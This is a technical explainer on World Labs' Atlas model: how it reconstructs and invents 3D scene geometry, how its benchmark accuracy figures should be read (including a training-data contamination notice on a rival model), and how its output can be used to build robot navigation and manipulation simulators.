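
Photographs that cover more of a place tend to overlap less, and pose estimation needs the overlap. If a corridor joins a kitchen and a bedroom, one picture of each room isn't enough. Somebody also has to photograph the corridor, and each picture has to show part of what the previous one shows.

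Software may not report that photographs don't overlap. *AMB3R* (2026), which presents a model that reconstructs scenes directly from photographs, describes a failure that can occur in large collections. A program groups pictures that look alike but come from different locations. The model then produces false geometry to connect them and assigns it moderate confidence, which is high enough to pass the step meant to remove bad matches. The paper calls the resulting errors irreversible. This could easily happen in an office building with the same door and carpet on every floor.

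A user can avoid pose estimation by placing the photographs by hand, but then the layout is only as accurate as the user's measurements. Suppose the kitchen and the bedroom are 7 metres apart, but the user places them 4 metres apart. Atlas could generate a convincing 4-metre corridor, with doors and a carpet, and nothing in the photographs would contradict it. World Labs demonstrated this ability with unrelated images, where inventing a connecting space is a creative feature because no real corridor exists.

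### Finding the invented parts

Generative models can remove real things as well as add false ones. Vuong and colleagues trained a video diffusion model to repair flawed renderings of 3D scenes. Some frames in each video were already clean, and a marker identified them. In one example, they left the marker off a clean frame that showed a wet floor sign. The model treated the frame as damaged and repainted it without the sign, and a nearby frame also lost real content. With the marker in place, the sign stayed. A photograph given to the model protects real details only if the model gives it enough weight.

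The same researchers found invented structures that looked believable in each frame but were inconsistent between frames. In one video, a tree-like shape changed position and form as the camera moved. Software that tried to recover the camera poses from that video tracked the false tree and got the poses wrong. To correct this, the team generated five versions of each video, ranked them by how accurately the poses could be recovered, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. Pose accuracy rose by 7.2%.

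*AdaGS* (2026) applies a similar check to individual pixels. It compares a generated view with the two nearest reference frames and scores each pixel 0, ½ or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both frames contain a match. Generated regions can influence the reconstruction only where at least one frame contains a match. *OracleGS* (2025) scores generated views for uncertainty and gives uncertain areas less weight. In a scene with a potted ficus, it flagged a leaf structure that was inconsistent with the other views. In a scene with a bicycle, it flagged the background, which the input photographs had barely covered.

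Consistency checks catch invented details only when they contradict something else. If a model invents a house and keeps it in place from every angle, these checks won't catch it, and only another photograph or a visit can show that the house is wrong. Atlas is built for 3D consistency, and the better a model becomes at it, the fewer of its inventions these checks will find.

Software can mark which parts of the completed kitchen the photographs support. A program can take each point, work out where it would fall in each photograph, and compare its distance from the camera with the depth map there. If a point on the bowl is 4 metres from the doorway camera and the depth map also gives 4 metres, the photograph supports it. A point at 5 metres along the same line of sight is hidden behind the bowl, so Atlas made it up unless another photograph shows it. Atlas also made up any point outside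 the frame of every photograph. A point at 3 metres on that line conflicts with the photograph, because it is in front of something the camera saw clearly. The launch post doesn't mention marking Atlas's splats this way, but users who have the camera poses and the observed-only depth maps could do it themselves.

### Building records and robot maps

World Labs says people can use Atlas to inspect progress on a construction site. An inspector needs to know what is unusual or missing, such as a staircase that still has no handrail. A model trained on many finished staircases is likely to add one. This shouldn't matter much if the photographs show the whole staircase, but if they show only the bottom half, the completed scene may include a handrail that nobody has installed, and the inspector may sign off on it. If the model had left the top half blank, the inspector would have gone back to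 photograph it.

People may also use a reconstruction when they can no longer visit the original place or ask whoever made the record. After a house fire, an insurer or restorer might work from an earlier splat scene without knowing which rooms the owner photographed. A reader in johnsutor's thread feared that police and prosecutors would show jurors believable "crime scene recreation" videos that were entirely fabricated. Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, observes that reconstructions of real spaces are becoming harder to tell apart from plausible generated ones, and has been working on a "nutrition label" for synthetic media. A useful label for a reconstructed building would have to apply to each surface, because one scene can contain an accurate kitchen and an invented pantry.

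If Atlas adds a nonexistent wall to a robot's map, the robot takes a detour, but it could fall down the stairs if Atlas fills in a floor across the top of an unphotographed stairwell. The observed-only mode leaves the stairwell blank, so a route planner can treat it as unexplored and have the robot approach slowly.

Completion can still help if the robot treats it as a guess. Another reader in the thread compared this with the way people imagine a route before they walk it and correct what they imagined as they go. A robot could plan a route on the guess that a corridor continues around a corner, then replace the guess with its own sensor readings when it arrives. This is safe only if the robot can tell which parts of the map are guesses. Wrong guesses matter less for a robot that only practises in the reconstructed kitchen and will work in a different one, since an imaginary broom behind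 the refrigerator is one more object to practise around.

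## How accurate the reconstructions are

For its launch post, World Labs tested Atlas's geometry on seven public datasets with measured 3D positions. In each trial, a model received a set of images with their camera poses and predicted a 3D point for every pixel. World Labs ran the same test on five open-source models that specialize in 3D reconstruction instead of copying scores from their papers, because research groups choose images and align results in different ways. Atlas had the lowest average error and came first on six of the seven datasets.

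Each predicted point belongs to a pixel in a photograph, so the test covers only surfaces that a camera recorded. In the kitchen, it would check the countertop, the kettle and the bowl, but not the broom that Atlas generated behind the refrigerator. The scores therefore apply only to the observed-only mode, and the completion mode remains untested.

### AbsRel for 3D points

World Labs reports AbsRel, or mean absolute relative error, which is the average size of a geometric error divided by the true distance. The company didn't publish its formula. The natural one for points is

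AbsRel = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖ / ‖pᵢ‖

where pᵢ is the true position of a point relative to the camera, p̂ᵢ is the predicted position, and N is the number of points. In the doorway photograph, the bowl is 0.8 metres to the right, 0.6 metres down and 4 metres ahead, or 4.12 metres away in a straight line. Suppose a model puts it at 0.82, 0.615 and 4.1 metres. The prediction is about 10 centimetres too far away, and 0.103 / 4.12 = 0.025, or 25 thousandths.

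Atlas's average error is 25.3 thousandths of the distance, so a reconstruction would typically be off by about 10.1 centimetres at 4 metres. The closest rival, Pi3X, averages 28.7 thousandths, or 11.5 centimetres at 4 metres. Atlas's error is about 12% lower.

Researchers more often use AbsRel for depth maps and score 3D points in other ways. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who introduced Pi3X's predecessor, Pi3, in *π³*, measured accuracy, the distance from each predicted point to the nearest true point, and completion, the distance from each true point to the nearest predicted point. Nearest-point measures can miss errors. If a model wrongly places the kettle against the wall, the kettle's points are close to the true wall, so the accuracy score hardly suffers.

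VGGT-Ω, another model in World Labs' comparison, is the successor to VGGT. To compare versions of the model, the paper *VGGT-Ω* (2026) compares each predicted point with the true point for the same pixel. It avoids nearest-point matching because large surfaces such as walls and floors can dominate the result. World Labs' test also pairs points by pixel, so the misplaced kettle's error would count in full.

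The other choice that affects the numbers is how to treat scale. Before calculating AbsRel, the Pi3 team multiplied all the predicted depths in a video by a single number, chosen to fit the true depths as closely as possible. After such a correction, a kitchen that is 10% too small in every direction but otherwise accurate gets a perfect score. World Labs doesn't say whether it made such a correction. The poses in the test include the distances between cameras, so Atlas had the information to get the size right, but the scores may not show whether it did. Size matters for tasks such as checking whether a refrigerator will fit through a door.

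### Results on seven datasets

The table gives AbsRel in thousandths, so lower is better. The last column gives the range for the other three specialist models.

| Dataset | Scenes | Atlas | Pi3X | VGGT-Ω | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRGBD | Computer-generated rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 11.3–20.2 |
| DTU | Single objects in a laboratory | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 11.9–18.2 |
| ETH3D | Buildings and outdoor areas | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 | 23.8–34.8 |
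| ScanNet | Real rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 | 36.6 | 17.4–37.0 |
| 7-Scenes | Real rooms | 37.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 | 44.4–50.8 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 47.0–60.8 |
| KITTI | Streets, from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 101.4 | 74.8–115.3 |
| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 34.7–47.7 |

Roughly two thirds of Atlas's lead over Pi3X in average error comes from two datasets, NRGBD and ETH3D, where its error is about half as large. On KITTI the models are practically tied, with a gap of 4 millimetres at a distance of 20 metres, and on Tanks and Temples they have the same score. World Labs gave no margins of error, so the KITTI result shouldn't count as a win for either.

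The averages also understate how well VGGT-Ω did. It beat Pi3X on four of the seven datasets, but its high errors on KITTI and ScanNet put it well behind overall. VGGT-Ω might be a reasonable choice for photographs of sculptures or building exteriors, but Pi3X is the better choice for streets.

Atlas does well on nearly every dataset, which is unusual for a model that also generates videos and panoramas. Picking the best of the five specialists for each dataset would give an average error of 26.7, slightly higher than Atlas's. So World Labs' claim that one general model can match or beat the specialists holds on this test, though Atlas's lead on some datasets is tiny.

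### Rooms and streets

Atlas's error on KITTI is more than nine times its error on NRGBD. For a surface 4 metres away, the results on the three indoor datasets imply average errors of 2.6 centimetres on NRGBD, 5 on ScanNet and 15 on 7-Scenes. The error in a real kitchen would probably fall within this range, since NRGBD's rooms are computer-generated, with no blurred photographs or imperfect measurements.

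An error of 5 centimetres hardly matters to somebody planning where to put a sofa, or to a wheeled robot crossing an open room, but a robot arm reaching for the middle of a mug 10 centimetres wide would arrive at its edge. The arm would need its own cameras to correct the last few centimetres.

Some of the measured error may come from the datasets. The VGGT-Ω paper reports that in parts of ScanNet++, a newer relative of ScanNet, the depth recorded for the back of a chair is really the depth of the floor or wall behind it, so a model that places the chair correctly is marked wrong. The data also contains fragments of nonexistent structures around a hanging lamp. Because all models are scored against the same faulty measurements, the faults affect the size of the errors more than the ranking of the models.

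On streets, an error of 6% is 1.2 metres for a car 20 metres away and 3 metres for a building 50 metres away. A scene with such errors can still look convincing from the middle of the road, but it isn't accurate enough to use as a survey and could place a parked car partly on the pavement.

One likely reason is the way a car moves. A camera on a car usually faces forward, and moving forward shifts nearby objects in the picture much less than moving sideways does. If the camera moves forward by B, an object at depth Z and a distance X to the side shifts by

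shift = f · X · B / (Z · (Z − B))

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a signpost 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side shifts by about 5 pixels when the camera moves 1 metre forward, and by 50 when it moves 1 metre sideways. A matching error of one pixel could therefore misplace the post by 3 to 4.5 metres after the forward move, but by only about 40 centimetres after the sideways one. An object straight ahead doesn't shift at all when the camera moves forward, so its depth has to come from its growing size in the image or from what the network has learned about streets.

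Scale is also harder to judge outdoors. When the Pi3 team changed its model to predict shapes but not their absolute size, the average accuracy error fell from 0.229 to 0.197 on ETH3D and stayed at 0.020 on 7-Scenes.

Seven datasets can't represent every kind of building. In *Towards Reconstructing Geographically Diverse Architecture with 3D Foundation Models*, Averbuch-Elor (2026) tested current reconstruction models on ArchWorld, a collection of landmarks from many parts of the world. The models' errors varied by region, and the amount of training data from each region only partly explained the differences. Scene size, regional features of the architecture and distracting backgrounds also affected the errors. The results don't include Atlas, but they are a good reason not to assume that its accuracy on ETH3D will carry over to a temple or a crowded market street.

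### How many photographs

World Labs describes the task as reconstruction from "sparse" views but doesn't say how many images each model received. The number of images can greatly affect accuracy. The Pi3 team tested its model on sparsely and densely sampled versions of the same scenes. With dense sampling, the average accuracy error fell from 0.047 to 0.016 on 7-Scenes and from 0.026 to 0.015 on NRGBD. The VGGT-Ω team used 10 frames per scene in its comparison.

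World Labs also claims that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction. An average error of 25.3 thousandths would strongly support this if it came from three images per scene, but would be much weaker evidence if it came from ten. World Labs has the data to settle this by charting error against the number of photographs.

### The contamination notice on VGGT-Ω

On August 18, two weeks before Atlas launched, the repository for VGGT-Ω carried a notice about possible contamination of the model's training data with test material. In Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), the developers announced on September 8 that they had retrained the model and released a new checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, partly to "address a potential concern with the original checkpoint". They ask others to use the new checkpoint for future comparisons on the benchmarks they reported.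 They still recommend the original for everyday photographs, but have labelled it "no benchmarking".

World Labs published its results on September 1, a week before the new checkpoint came out, so it must have tested an older one. Contamination normally inflates a model's scores, because the model can partly memorize scenes it was trained on. If this happened, VGGT-Ω would score lower on unfamiliar places than it does in the table, and Atlas's real lead over it would be larger. VGGT-Ω's win on Tanks and Temples might also disappear.

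Contamination may have had little effect on the ETH3D and NRGBD scores, if the figures in the revised *VGGT-Ω* paper come from the retrained model. The paper lists depth errors of 12 thousandths on ETH3D and 11 on NRGBD for the version with 1 billion parameters, and World Labs measured 11.4 and 10.5. On 7-Scenes, the paper lists 60 and World Labs measured 45.2, a gap that could come from contamination or from the different test procedures. The paper has no results for Tanks and Temples.

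None of this affects the 12% lead over Pi3X, a separate model. But Atlas could have the same problem. World Labs hasn't disclosed Atlas's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it included some of the test scenes. If it did, Atlas's lead over every rival would look larger than it really is.

Training on one part of a dataset and testing on another gives a model practice with similar rooms and cameras, but it isn't contamination. The Pi3 and VGGT-Ω teams both included ScanNet in their training data. VGGT-Ω's error on ScanNet is still almost three times Atlas's, so training on a dataset doesn't guarantee a good score on it.

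A larger VGGT-Ω might also have come closer to Atlas. The VGGT-Ω team trained a 10-billion-parameter version, which lowered the depth errors from 12 to 9 on ETH3D, from 11 to 7 on NRGBD and from 60 to 50 on 7-Scenes. Facebook Research lists only 1-billion-parameter versions for download, so World Labs probably used one of those. Reducing the VGGT-Ω errors World Labs reported by the same proportions gives about 8.6, 6.7 and 37.7, close to Atlas's 9.3, 6.5 and 37.8. This rough estimate, based on rounded numbers, suggests that Atlas's lead over the specialist models depends partly on which of them are publicly available.

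### An advantage from the camera poses

Every trial included the camera poses, but VGGT-Ω and the original Pi3 accept only images and estimate the poses themselves. World Labs doesn't explain how it handled baselines that can't take poses as input. It may have used the true poses to line up their results afterwards, or scored each photograph's points relative to the camera that took it.

If the comparison placed all the points in one shared space, models that weren't given the camera poses were at a disadvantage. An error of one degree in a camera's orientation moves a surface 4 metres away by 7 centimetres, which adds about 17 thousandths to its error. True poses help a model triangulate even when its orientation errors don't count, because it can search for the cupboard handle along a known line in the second photograph without also having to work out the cameras' positions.

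The VGGT-Ω team reports that, in preliminary experiments, briefly retraining its model with extra inputs such as camera parameters was highly effective. The specialists might therefore have done better if they could have used the poses. The test is still fair for users who know their cameras' positions, for example from a robot's tracking system. Someone with three phone pictures and no poses needs software to estimate the poses first, and its mistakes add to Atlas's errors. World Labs published no results for this more common case.

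World Labs' camera-control test had a similar imbalance, since only Atlas received exact poses. World Labs described the camera paths to the five video models in text because that is the most common way to direct them. Each path had one to three movements, such as a pan or a crane shot, and Atlas's advantage grew as the paths became more complex. Raters preferred Atlas in 75% of comparisons with MiniMax H3, 81% with Gemini Omni Flash, 86% with Happy Horse 1.1, 93% with FLUX 3 and 94% with Seedance 2.5. They judged movement, not geometry, so the results don't show whether the distances in the videos were right.

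### Errors that an average hides

An average error of 25 thousandths, or 2.5%, can include much larger errors on a few surfaces. The VGGT-Ω team also counted how many predicted depths were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. For a wall 4 metres away, that means between 3.2 and 5 metres. On 7-Scenes, the 1-billion-parameter model had an average error of 6%, but 6.3% of its pixels fell outside this range. Most of the picture was more accurate than the average, and a few parts were much less accurate. World Labs published only averages for Atlas, so readers can't tell from its scores whether a reconstructed kitchen has small errors everywhere or one badly misplaced glass door.

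Many reconstruction models output a confidence value for each pixel, which should help users find the inaccurate parts. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction* (Cremers, 2026) checked these values for seven models on thirteen datasets. The values ranked the errors well, with lower-confidence pixels tending to be less accurate. But the models underestimated the size of their errors by a median factor of 2.4, and the mismatch grew with confidence. At the median factor, a predicted error of 4 centimetres would correspond to an actual error of nearly 10.

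A simple correction for each model and dataset reduced the factor to 1.35, and Cremers reduced it to 1.12 by using a few scenes with known geometry from the same dataset. But the corrected values were still noticeably off for two thirds of the scenes. A correction can be right on average while overstating the errors in one scene and understating them in another. The audit didn't include Atlas, and World Labs doesn't list confidence values among Atlas's outputs, so Atlas users have less information for judging a reconstruction's accuracy.

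### Testing the views nobody photographed

World Labs calls Atlas a major step towards solving novel view synthesis from a few images, but its reconstruction benchmark doesn't test new views. The usual way to do so is to hold back a photograph. With the kitchen, a tester would give Atlas the pictures from the doorway and the far end of the table, request a view from the pose of the sink photograph, and compare the result with the real picture. One common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for colour values between 0 and 1 is

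PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures. If every value is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the score is 20 decibels. Halving the differences adds 6 decibels.

Such a test would have to score visible and hidden areas separately. If the held-back photograph shows a rubbish bin where Atlas put a broom, the score drops, even though Atlas could not have inferred the bin from the other photographs. In areas that the other photographs do show, a low score would mean a reconstruction error. For hidden areas, it would be more useful to measure how often Atlas adds a wall, opening or large object that isn't there, since those mistakes can mislead a builder or a robot.

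The benchmark also scores only points from the input photographs, not the final 3D scene, so it can't detect errors from merging those points with generated views or turning them into splats. World Labs' home page now offers a tool for converting splats into meshes, another step where walls can shift or thin objects can vanish. None of the scores measure whether a robot that trains in the finished scene will succeed in the real one, and testing that requires robots.

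Outsiders have been able to test Atlas's accuracy since its general release on November 12, but no independent results appear to have been published by early December. A basic check needs only a phone and a tape measure. A tester could reconstruct a kitchen with the Viewfinder tool, set the scale from the refrigerator's width, and compare the counter height, table length and doorway width with the real measurements. Repeating this in twenty homes, with three, ten and thirty photographs of each, would reveal more about everyday use than a more precise ETH3D score would.

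## Generating what a moving robot's cameras would see

A policy driving a robot around a kitchen works in a closed loop, choosing each movement from what the robot currently senses. A navigation simulator has to replace everything in that loop except the policy. After each command, the simulator works out where the robot is, what its camera records, how far away the surfaces are, and whether the robot has hit something. Atlas supplies two of these four things.

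| After each command | Example in the kitchen | Does Atlas supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| New position | 10 centimetres farther in, turned 6° to the right | No, other software calculates it |
| Colour image | The floor and table legs ahead | Yes |
| Depth reading | Nearest table leg at 1.2 metres | Yes |
| Contact | The left wheel touches a chair | No, but other software can use Atlas's 3D data to check |

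### The launch demonstration

World Labs simulated different kinds of robots taking different paths through the two large environments it had reconstructed from 24 frames of phone video each. Atlas generated the images that cameras on the robots' bodies would record. World Labs said scanning spaces like these usually requires elaborate and expensive equipment.

The height of the robot's camera makes the task harder. People usually film with a phone about 1.5 metres above the floor, but a small wheeled robot may have its camera at 40 centimetres. From there it sees the underside of the table and the gap below the cupboards, which the phone may not have recorded. Atlas has to fill in those areas, which a low robot sees much of the time.

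World Labs published the results as videos, and its launch post doesn't say whether a policy was steering the robots or they were following paths someone had drawn, how long each image took to generate, or how accurate the depth readings were. SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026) described the images and readings as "highly precise", but the reconstruction benchmark covers only the viewpoints of the input photographs. A direct test would be to send a real robot along one of the simulated paths and compare its recordings with what Atlas generated.

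### One step through the kitchen

Suppose a robot with two driven wheels is 1 metre inside the kitchen doorway, facing straight ahead. The policy tells it to drive at 0.5 metres per second while turning right at 30° per second, and the simulator applies this command for 0.2 seconds. Let x be the robot's distance to the right of the doorway, y its distance into the room, and θ its heading, measured clockwise from straight ahead. With speed v, turning rate ω and duration Δt, the new values are

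θ′ = θ + ω · Δt

x′ = x + v · Δt · sin(θ + ω · Δt / 2)

y′ = y + v · Δt · cos(θ + ω · Δt / 2)

The angle in the last two lines is the average heading during the step. The robot travels 10 centimetres and turns 6°, which puts it 1.10 metres into the room and half a centimetre to the right.

Next, the simulator checks for contact. It places the robot's outline, perhaps a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres, at the new position and looks for obstacles inside it. This check should come before image generation, because a robot blocked by a chair never reaches the new position. It requires a lasting record of the whole room, such as a mesh or a point cloud that combines many depth maps. The latest depth map isn't enough because the camera faces forward, and the robot's rear may swing into a chair leg as it turns.

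If the way is clear, the simulator calculates the camera's pose. The camera is mounted 20 centimetres ahead of the robot's centre and 40 centimetres above the floor, so it is now 1.30 metres into the room and about 3 centimetres to the right, facing 6° right. The simulator sends this pose to Atlas, which generates a colour image and a depth map for it. The policy receives both and outputs the next command.

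At five steps per second, one minute of driving produces 300 colour images and 300 depth maps. That is several times the "over a hundred" input images World Labs mentions, so the simulator may have to drop older frames from the context. If Atlas invented a stool under the table and the frames showing it have been dropped, the stool may look different when the robot comes back. Generating every view from the original photographs alone keeps the context small, but then nothing keeps the invented parts consistent from one frame to the next.

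A simulator can avoid this by keeping a permanent 3D scene and using a generative model only to clean up each view. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Image2Sim*, built a navigation simulator of this kind from images with depth and poses. For each new pose, it draws the stored splats and records how opaque they are at every pixel. A network then turns the drawing into a finished colour image and depth map, starting from

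start = A · X + (A · σ₁ + (1 − A) · σ₂) · ε

Here A is the opacity, from 0 to 1, X is the drawn colour or depth, ε is random noise, σ₁ is a small number and σ₂ is a large one. Where the splats are solid, A is 1 and the network starts from the drawn value with slight noise. In a hole, A is 0 and the network starts from strong noise alone. It therefore generates new content mostly in the holes and tends to leave the refrigerator as drawn.

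A separate part of *Image2Sim* handles movement. It divides the scene into small cubes, marks which ones a robot can cross, and tests the cubes within the robot's outline. It rejects moves into obstacles but lets the robot slide along a wall. Wang and colleagues argue that generative world models generally lack lasting 3D structure and geometry for detecting collisions. Atlas partly provides lasting 3D structure through its posed images and depth maps, but it still needs other software for the collision geometry.

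### Exporting the scene to a physics simulator

Developers can also use the generative model only once, to build the scene, and then simulate the robot's movement in an ordinary simulator. The splats provide the images, and a mesh provides the surfaces the robot can hit. The examples below use Marble, but much the same process should work with Atlas now that World Labs offers a tool for turning splats into meshes.

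Lightwheel, a company that builds simulations for testing robots, used Marble this way in a series of demonstrations. According to World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025), each began with as little as one 360-degree image or a few casual photographs. Marble turned the images into a splat world. The team converted the world to USD, a file format for 3D scenes, and loaded it into Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. Lightwheel then added its "SimReady" objects, which have realistic physical properties, along with robots, sensors, tasks and scoring. The company can use the same worlds to train robots and compare them in RoboFinals, its evaluation platform.

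A tutorial by NVIDIA goes through the work inside Isaac Sim, using a ready-made Marble kitchen:

1. The user downloads the kitchen as millions of splats and as a collider mesh, and converts the splats to USD.
2. In Isaac Sim, the user adds a flat ground plane and moves the splats until the kitchen floor lies on it. The tiles on the kitchen wall help to get the rotation right.
3. The user places a cube with 1-metre sides in the kitchen and adjusts the scale until the stove and cabinets look the right size beside it. In the tutorial, the kitchen had to be twice as large.
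4. The user turns the cube into a solid object and starts the simulation. The cube rests on the ground plane but passes straight through the splats.
5. The user imports the collider mesh, rotates it by 90° to line up with the splats, switches on collisions and makes the mesh invisible.
6. The user adds Nova Carter, a wheeled robot, and drives it with the keyboard through a camera on its body, checking that it stays on the floor and bumps into the counters.

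In another Marble project, the researcher Hang Yin had ANYmal, a four-legged robot, find its way around the furniture of a generated house while a second robot, Spot, inspected the kitchen. World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025) describes the same setup, with splats used for the images and the mesh for contact.

World Labs says Marble cut the time to create an environment from weeks to minutes. NVIDIA estimates a few hours for the whole process, which is more realistic for someone who also has to align the scene and add a robot. Neither the Lightwheel case study nor the tutorial reports robot performance, so they are evidence that the process works, but not that it produces better robots.

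World Labs describes Lightwheel's environments as "digital cousins", which are physically plausible and typical of their kind but not exact copies of real places. They suit a robot that has to cope with kitchens in general. A company that wants to know whether its robot can get around a particular hospital needs an accurate copy of that hospital. Atlas could improve on Marble for this purpose because its reconstructions are more faithful.

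### Choosing between the two methods

An ordinary graphics processor can draw an exported scene quickly. The scene gives the same image every time the robot returns to a pose, which makes it easier to compare two policies fairly, but its faults also stay the same. A reader in johnsutor's thread noticed that a drum set and a vending machine in the worlds on World Labs' site looked like flat layers that visitors couldn't walk around, and got no reply. A robot that approached such a vending machine from the side would see a thin sheet.

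Atlas can generate a complete image for every view, even where the splats have holes, but the images still have to match the surfaces the simulator uses for contact. According to Niantic Spatial (2026), which builds 3D maps of real places, if the visible wall and the collision wall are a few centimetres apart, the policy learns to brush through obstacles it can see or steer around ones that aren't there, and it does the same on the real robot. Niantic Spatial avoids this by deriving the splats and mesh from one reconstruction, while NVIDIA's tutorial relies on the user to align the scene.

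World Labs says of Atlas, "The world and the robot's view of it come from the same model." This should help the generated images match the exported mesh, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. If Atlas generates an image of the pantry door and the mesh has the door frame 5 centimetres farther left than the image shows, the policy is trained on contradictory data. Developers can check for this by comparing each generated depth map with distances measured in the mesh.

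When the two layers match, a reconstruction can be a very good place to train. Niantic Spatial worked with Flexion, which makes software for humanoid robots, on a policy that steers using only colour images. They compared it with three other policies in simulation, using reconstructions of their own two offices. Each policy made 1,024 attempts to reach a target, and all four had the same starting points and targets.

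| Policy's sensor | Where it trained | Success, Flexion office | Success, Niantic Spatial office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Splat reconstruction of the site | 97.8% | 75.0% |
| Depth | Generated scene without textures | 93.8% | 70.9% |
| Colour | Synthetic office with textures | Below the depth policy | Below the depth policy |
| Colour | Generated scene without textures | Below the depth policy | Below the depth policy |

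The first policy had an advantage because it was trained in the place where it was tested. Reconstructing a particular site is meant to provide that advantage, but the test doesn't show how the policy would do in an unfamiliar office. It does show that realistic images matter a great deal for policies that use colour, and Atlas is best at producing such images.

### Moving scenes

The kitchen example so far has had no one moving in it. World Labs' evidence that Atlas can handle movement comes mainly from reframing video. A few of the company's engineers and researchers filmed events with phones and action cameras, using tripods and clamps that fit in a backpack. Atlas reconstructed each scene from three to five camera views. Film crews normally need a studio full of synchronised cameras to freeze a moment and move around it, an effect known as "bullet time".

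A reader in johnsutor's thread noticed that time froze in the videos and that they always returned to the view of a real camera before time moved on. The reader suspected that Atlas was less consistent over time than in space. In reply, cofounder jcjohns cited the cars in the candy New York and the gentle waves near the end of the one-minute video.

The cars and the waves are only a partial answer, because Atlas invented them and they just have to look believable. Showing a real person from a new angle while they keep walking is harder, because the result has to match what happened.

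During each step a robot takes, its camera moves and time passes. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 centimetres during the 0.2-second step in the kitchen, almost three times as far as the robot. A policy trained only in static scenes never learns to wait for a person to pass, and it may learn to act as if nothing around it will move.

Developers usually add moving people and objects to a static reconstruction separately. Niantic Spatial's scenes are also static, and its developers add people and other robots later in the simulator. *Image2Sim*'s scenes are static too, but *ReaDy-Go* (2026) presents a splat simulation with moving obstacles for training robots to navigate one specific environment. With Atlas, a developer could export the kitchen to Isaac Sim and have a simulated person walk through it. If Atlas generates the views directly, it would also have to draw that person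 in the right place in every frame, which World Labs hasn't demonstrated.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) lists shifting objects, growing clutter and changing light among the reasons why robots that succeed in laboratory demonstrations fail elsewhere. A reconstruction records the clutter and light of a single moment, so developers have to vary them. Anything the robot pushes or opens also needs simulated physics.

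### Errors that matter to a robot

Small depth errors matter most in tight spaces. A robot 60 centimetres wide has 10 centimetres to spare on each side of an 80-centimetre doorway. Among the indoor datasets World Labs tested, Atlas was least accurate on 7-Scenes. At the error measured there, a door frame 2 metres away would be off by 7.6 centimetres, which would use up most of the gap if the error were sideways. The error shrinks to about 2 centimetres at half a metre, so a policy that keeps using new images as the robot approaches can correct the path, but one that sets the path from across the room may not.

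Glass and thin objects cause larger errors. Niantic Spatial reports that depth cameras routinely struggle with glass doors and can miss tripods, railings and cables. A good simulator would reproduce these failures, because a policy trained on perfect depth readings learns to rely on them. The launch post says that Atlas generates the depth data a robot's sensors would record. It doesn't mention imitating the faults of any particular sensor, though developers could add these themselves.

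Invented geometry can mislead a policy in another way. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how a model given an image of an unfamiliar maze may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of another maze from its training data. The error occurs when the model encodes the image, before it predicts any movement, so its later predictions include the wrong walls. The equivalent in a building would be a generated image that shows an open doorway where the corridor actually ends. If the mesh has a wall there, the simulator penalizes the policy for driving through what looks like a doorway. If the mesh has the doorway too, the policy passes the test in simulation but fails in the real building.

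The same paper describes models whose next frame hardly depends on the action they receive. This seems less likely with Atlas, since it gets an exact pose for every frame and raters found that it followed camera paths well. Older video generators also had to invent the robot's movement. In a navigation test in *MMGR* (2025), Google's Veo 3 showed a humanoid robot moving around a pillar correctly, but the robot's appearance broke down five seconds in. OpenAI's Sora 2 produced smooth motion at the expense of keeping obstacles solid. With Atlas, other software calculates the movement, so a robot can't pass through a pillar merely because that makes a better-looking video.

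An error in scale affects every step. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the user doubled the size of the kitchen by eye. If the correct factor had been 2.2, an 80-centimetre doorway would be only 73 centimetres wide in the simulation, and a robot 75 centimetres wide would learn to avoid a doorway it could fit through. When the robot drove 50 centimetres, its view would also change as much as it should after 55, so the policy would misjudge how soon to brake. Measuring one cupboard in the real kitchen would prevent these errors, but a generated kitchen has no real counterpart to measure.

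### Speed and trial and error

Many robots learn through reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts. Over millions of attempts, Niantic Spatial and Flexion rewarded their policy for reaching the target and penalised it for collisions and falls.

A policy that needs one million attempts of 30 seconds each, at five images per second, would require 150 million images. At 15 frames per second, the top speed of World Labs' real-time version of Atlas, a single stream would take about 116 days to generate them. *Image2Sim* generates about 40 panoramas with depth per second on one consumer graphics card, which would cut this to 43 days. Niantic Spatial and Flexion rendered splats directly for many simulated robots at once on a single processor, and report that this is fast enough to train policies in hours. Running many copies of Atlas in parallel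 would reduce the time, but each copy needs a powerful cloud server.

Exporting the scene therefore makes more sense for reinforcement learning. Atlas's speed matters less if developers choose the paths in advance, because Atlas can then generate all the images before training starts. *One Scan is Enough* (2026) describes a system that also generates images before training, though it uses splats. The system picks tasks in a reconstructed scene, plans collision-free paths, renders what the robot would see along them, and writes matching instructions like those a person might give. A policy can then learn to connect the instructions and images with the right movements.

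A policy trained only on good paths has no examples of what happens after a mistake. If the robot drifts 30 centimetres towards the counter, its cameras show a view that never appeared in training, and it may drift farther. Developers can reduce this problem by having Atlas also generate views from slightly wrong positions, each paired with the movement that leads back to the path. They would still need the mesh to determine which of those positions are inside the counter.

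## Building simulations in which robots learn to handle objects

A robot that only drives around the reconstructed kitchen has to avoid the furniture. If it has to take a mug off the counter and put it in a drawer, the simulator also has to calculate how the mug and drawer respond to contact. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, reports that robotics researchers have long used simulation to teach robots to walk and roll, and now also use it to teach them to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts.

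### What a 3D picture leaves out

The mesh of a reconstructed kitchen is often one continuous surface. A mug is joined to the counter it sits on, so a simulated gripper can't lift it. A person or a program first has to cut the mug out, then fill in its underside and the patch of counter beneath it, which no photograph shows.

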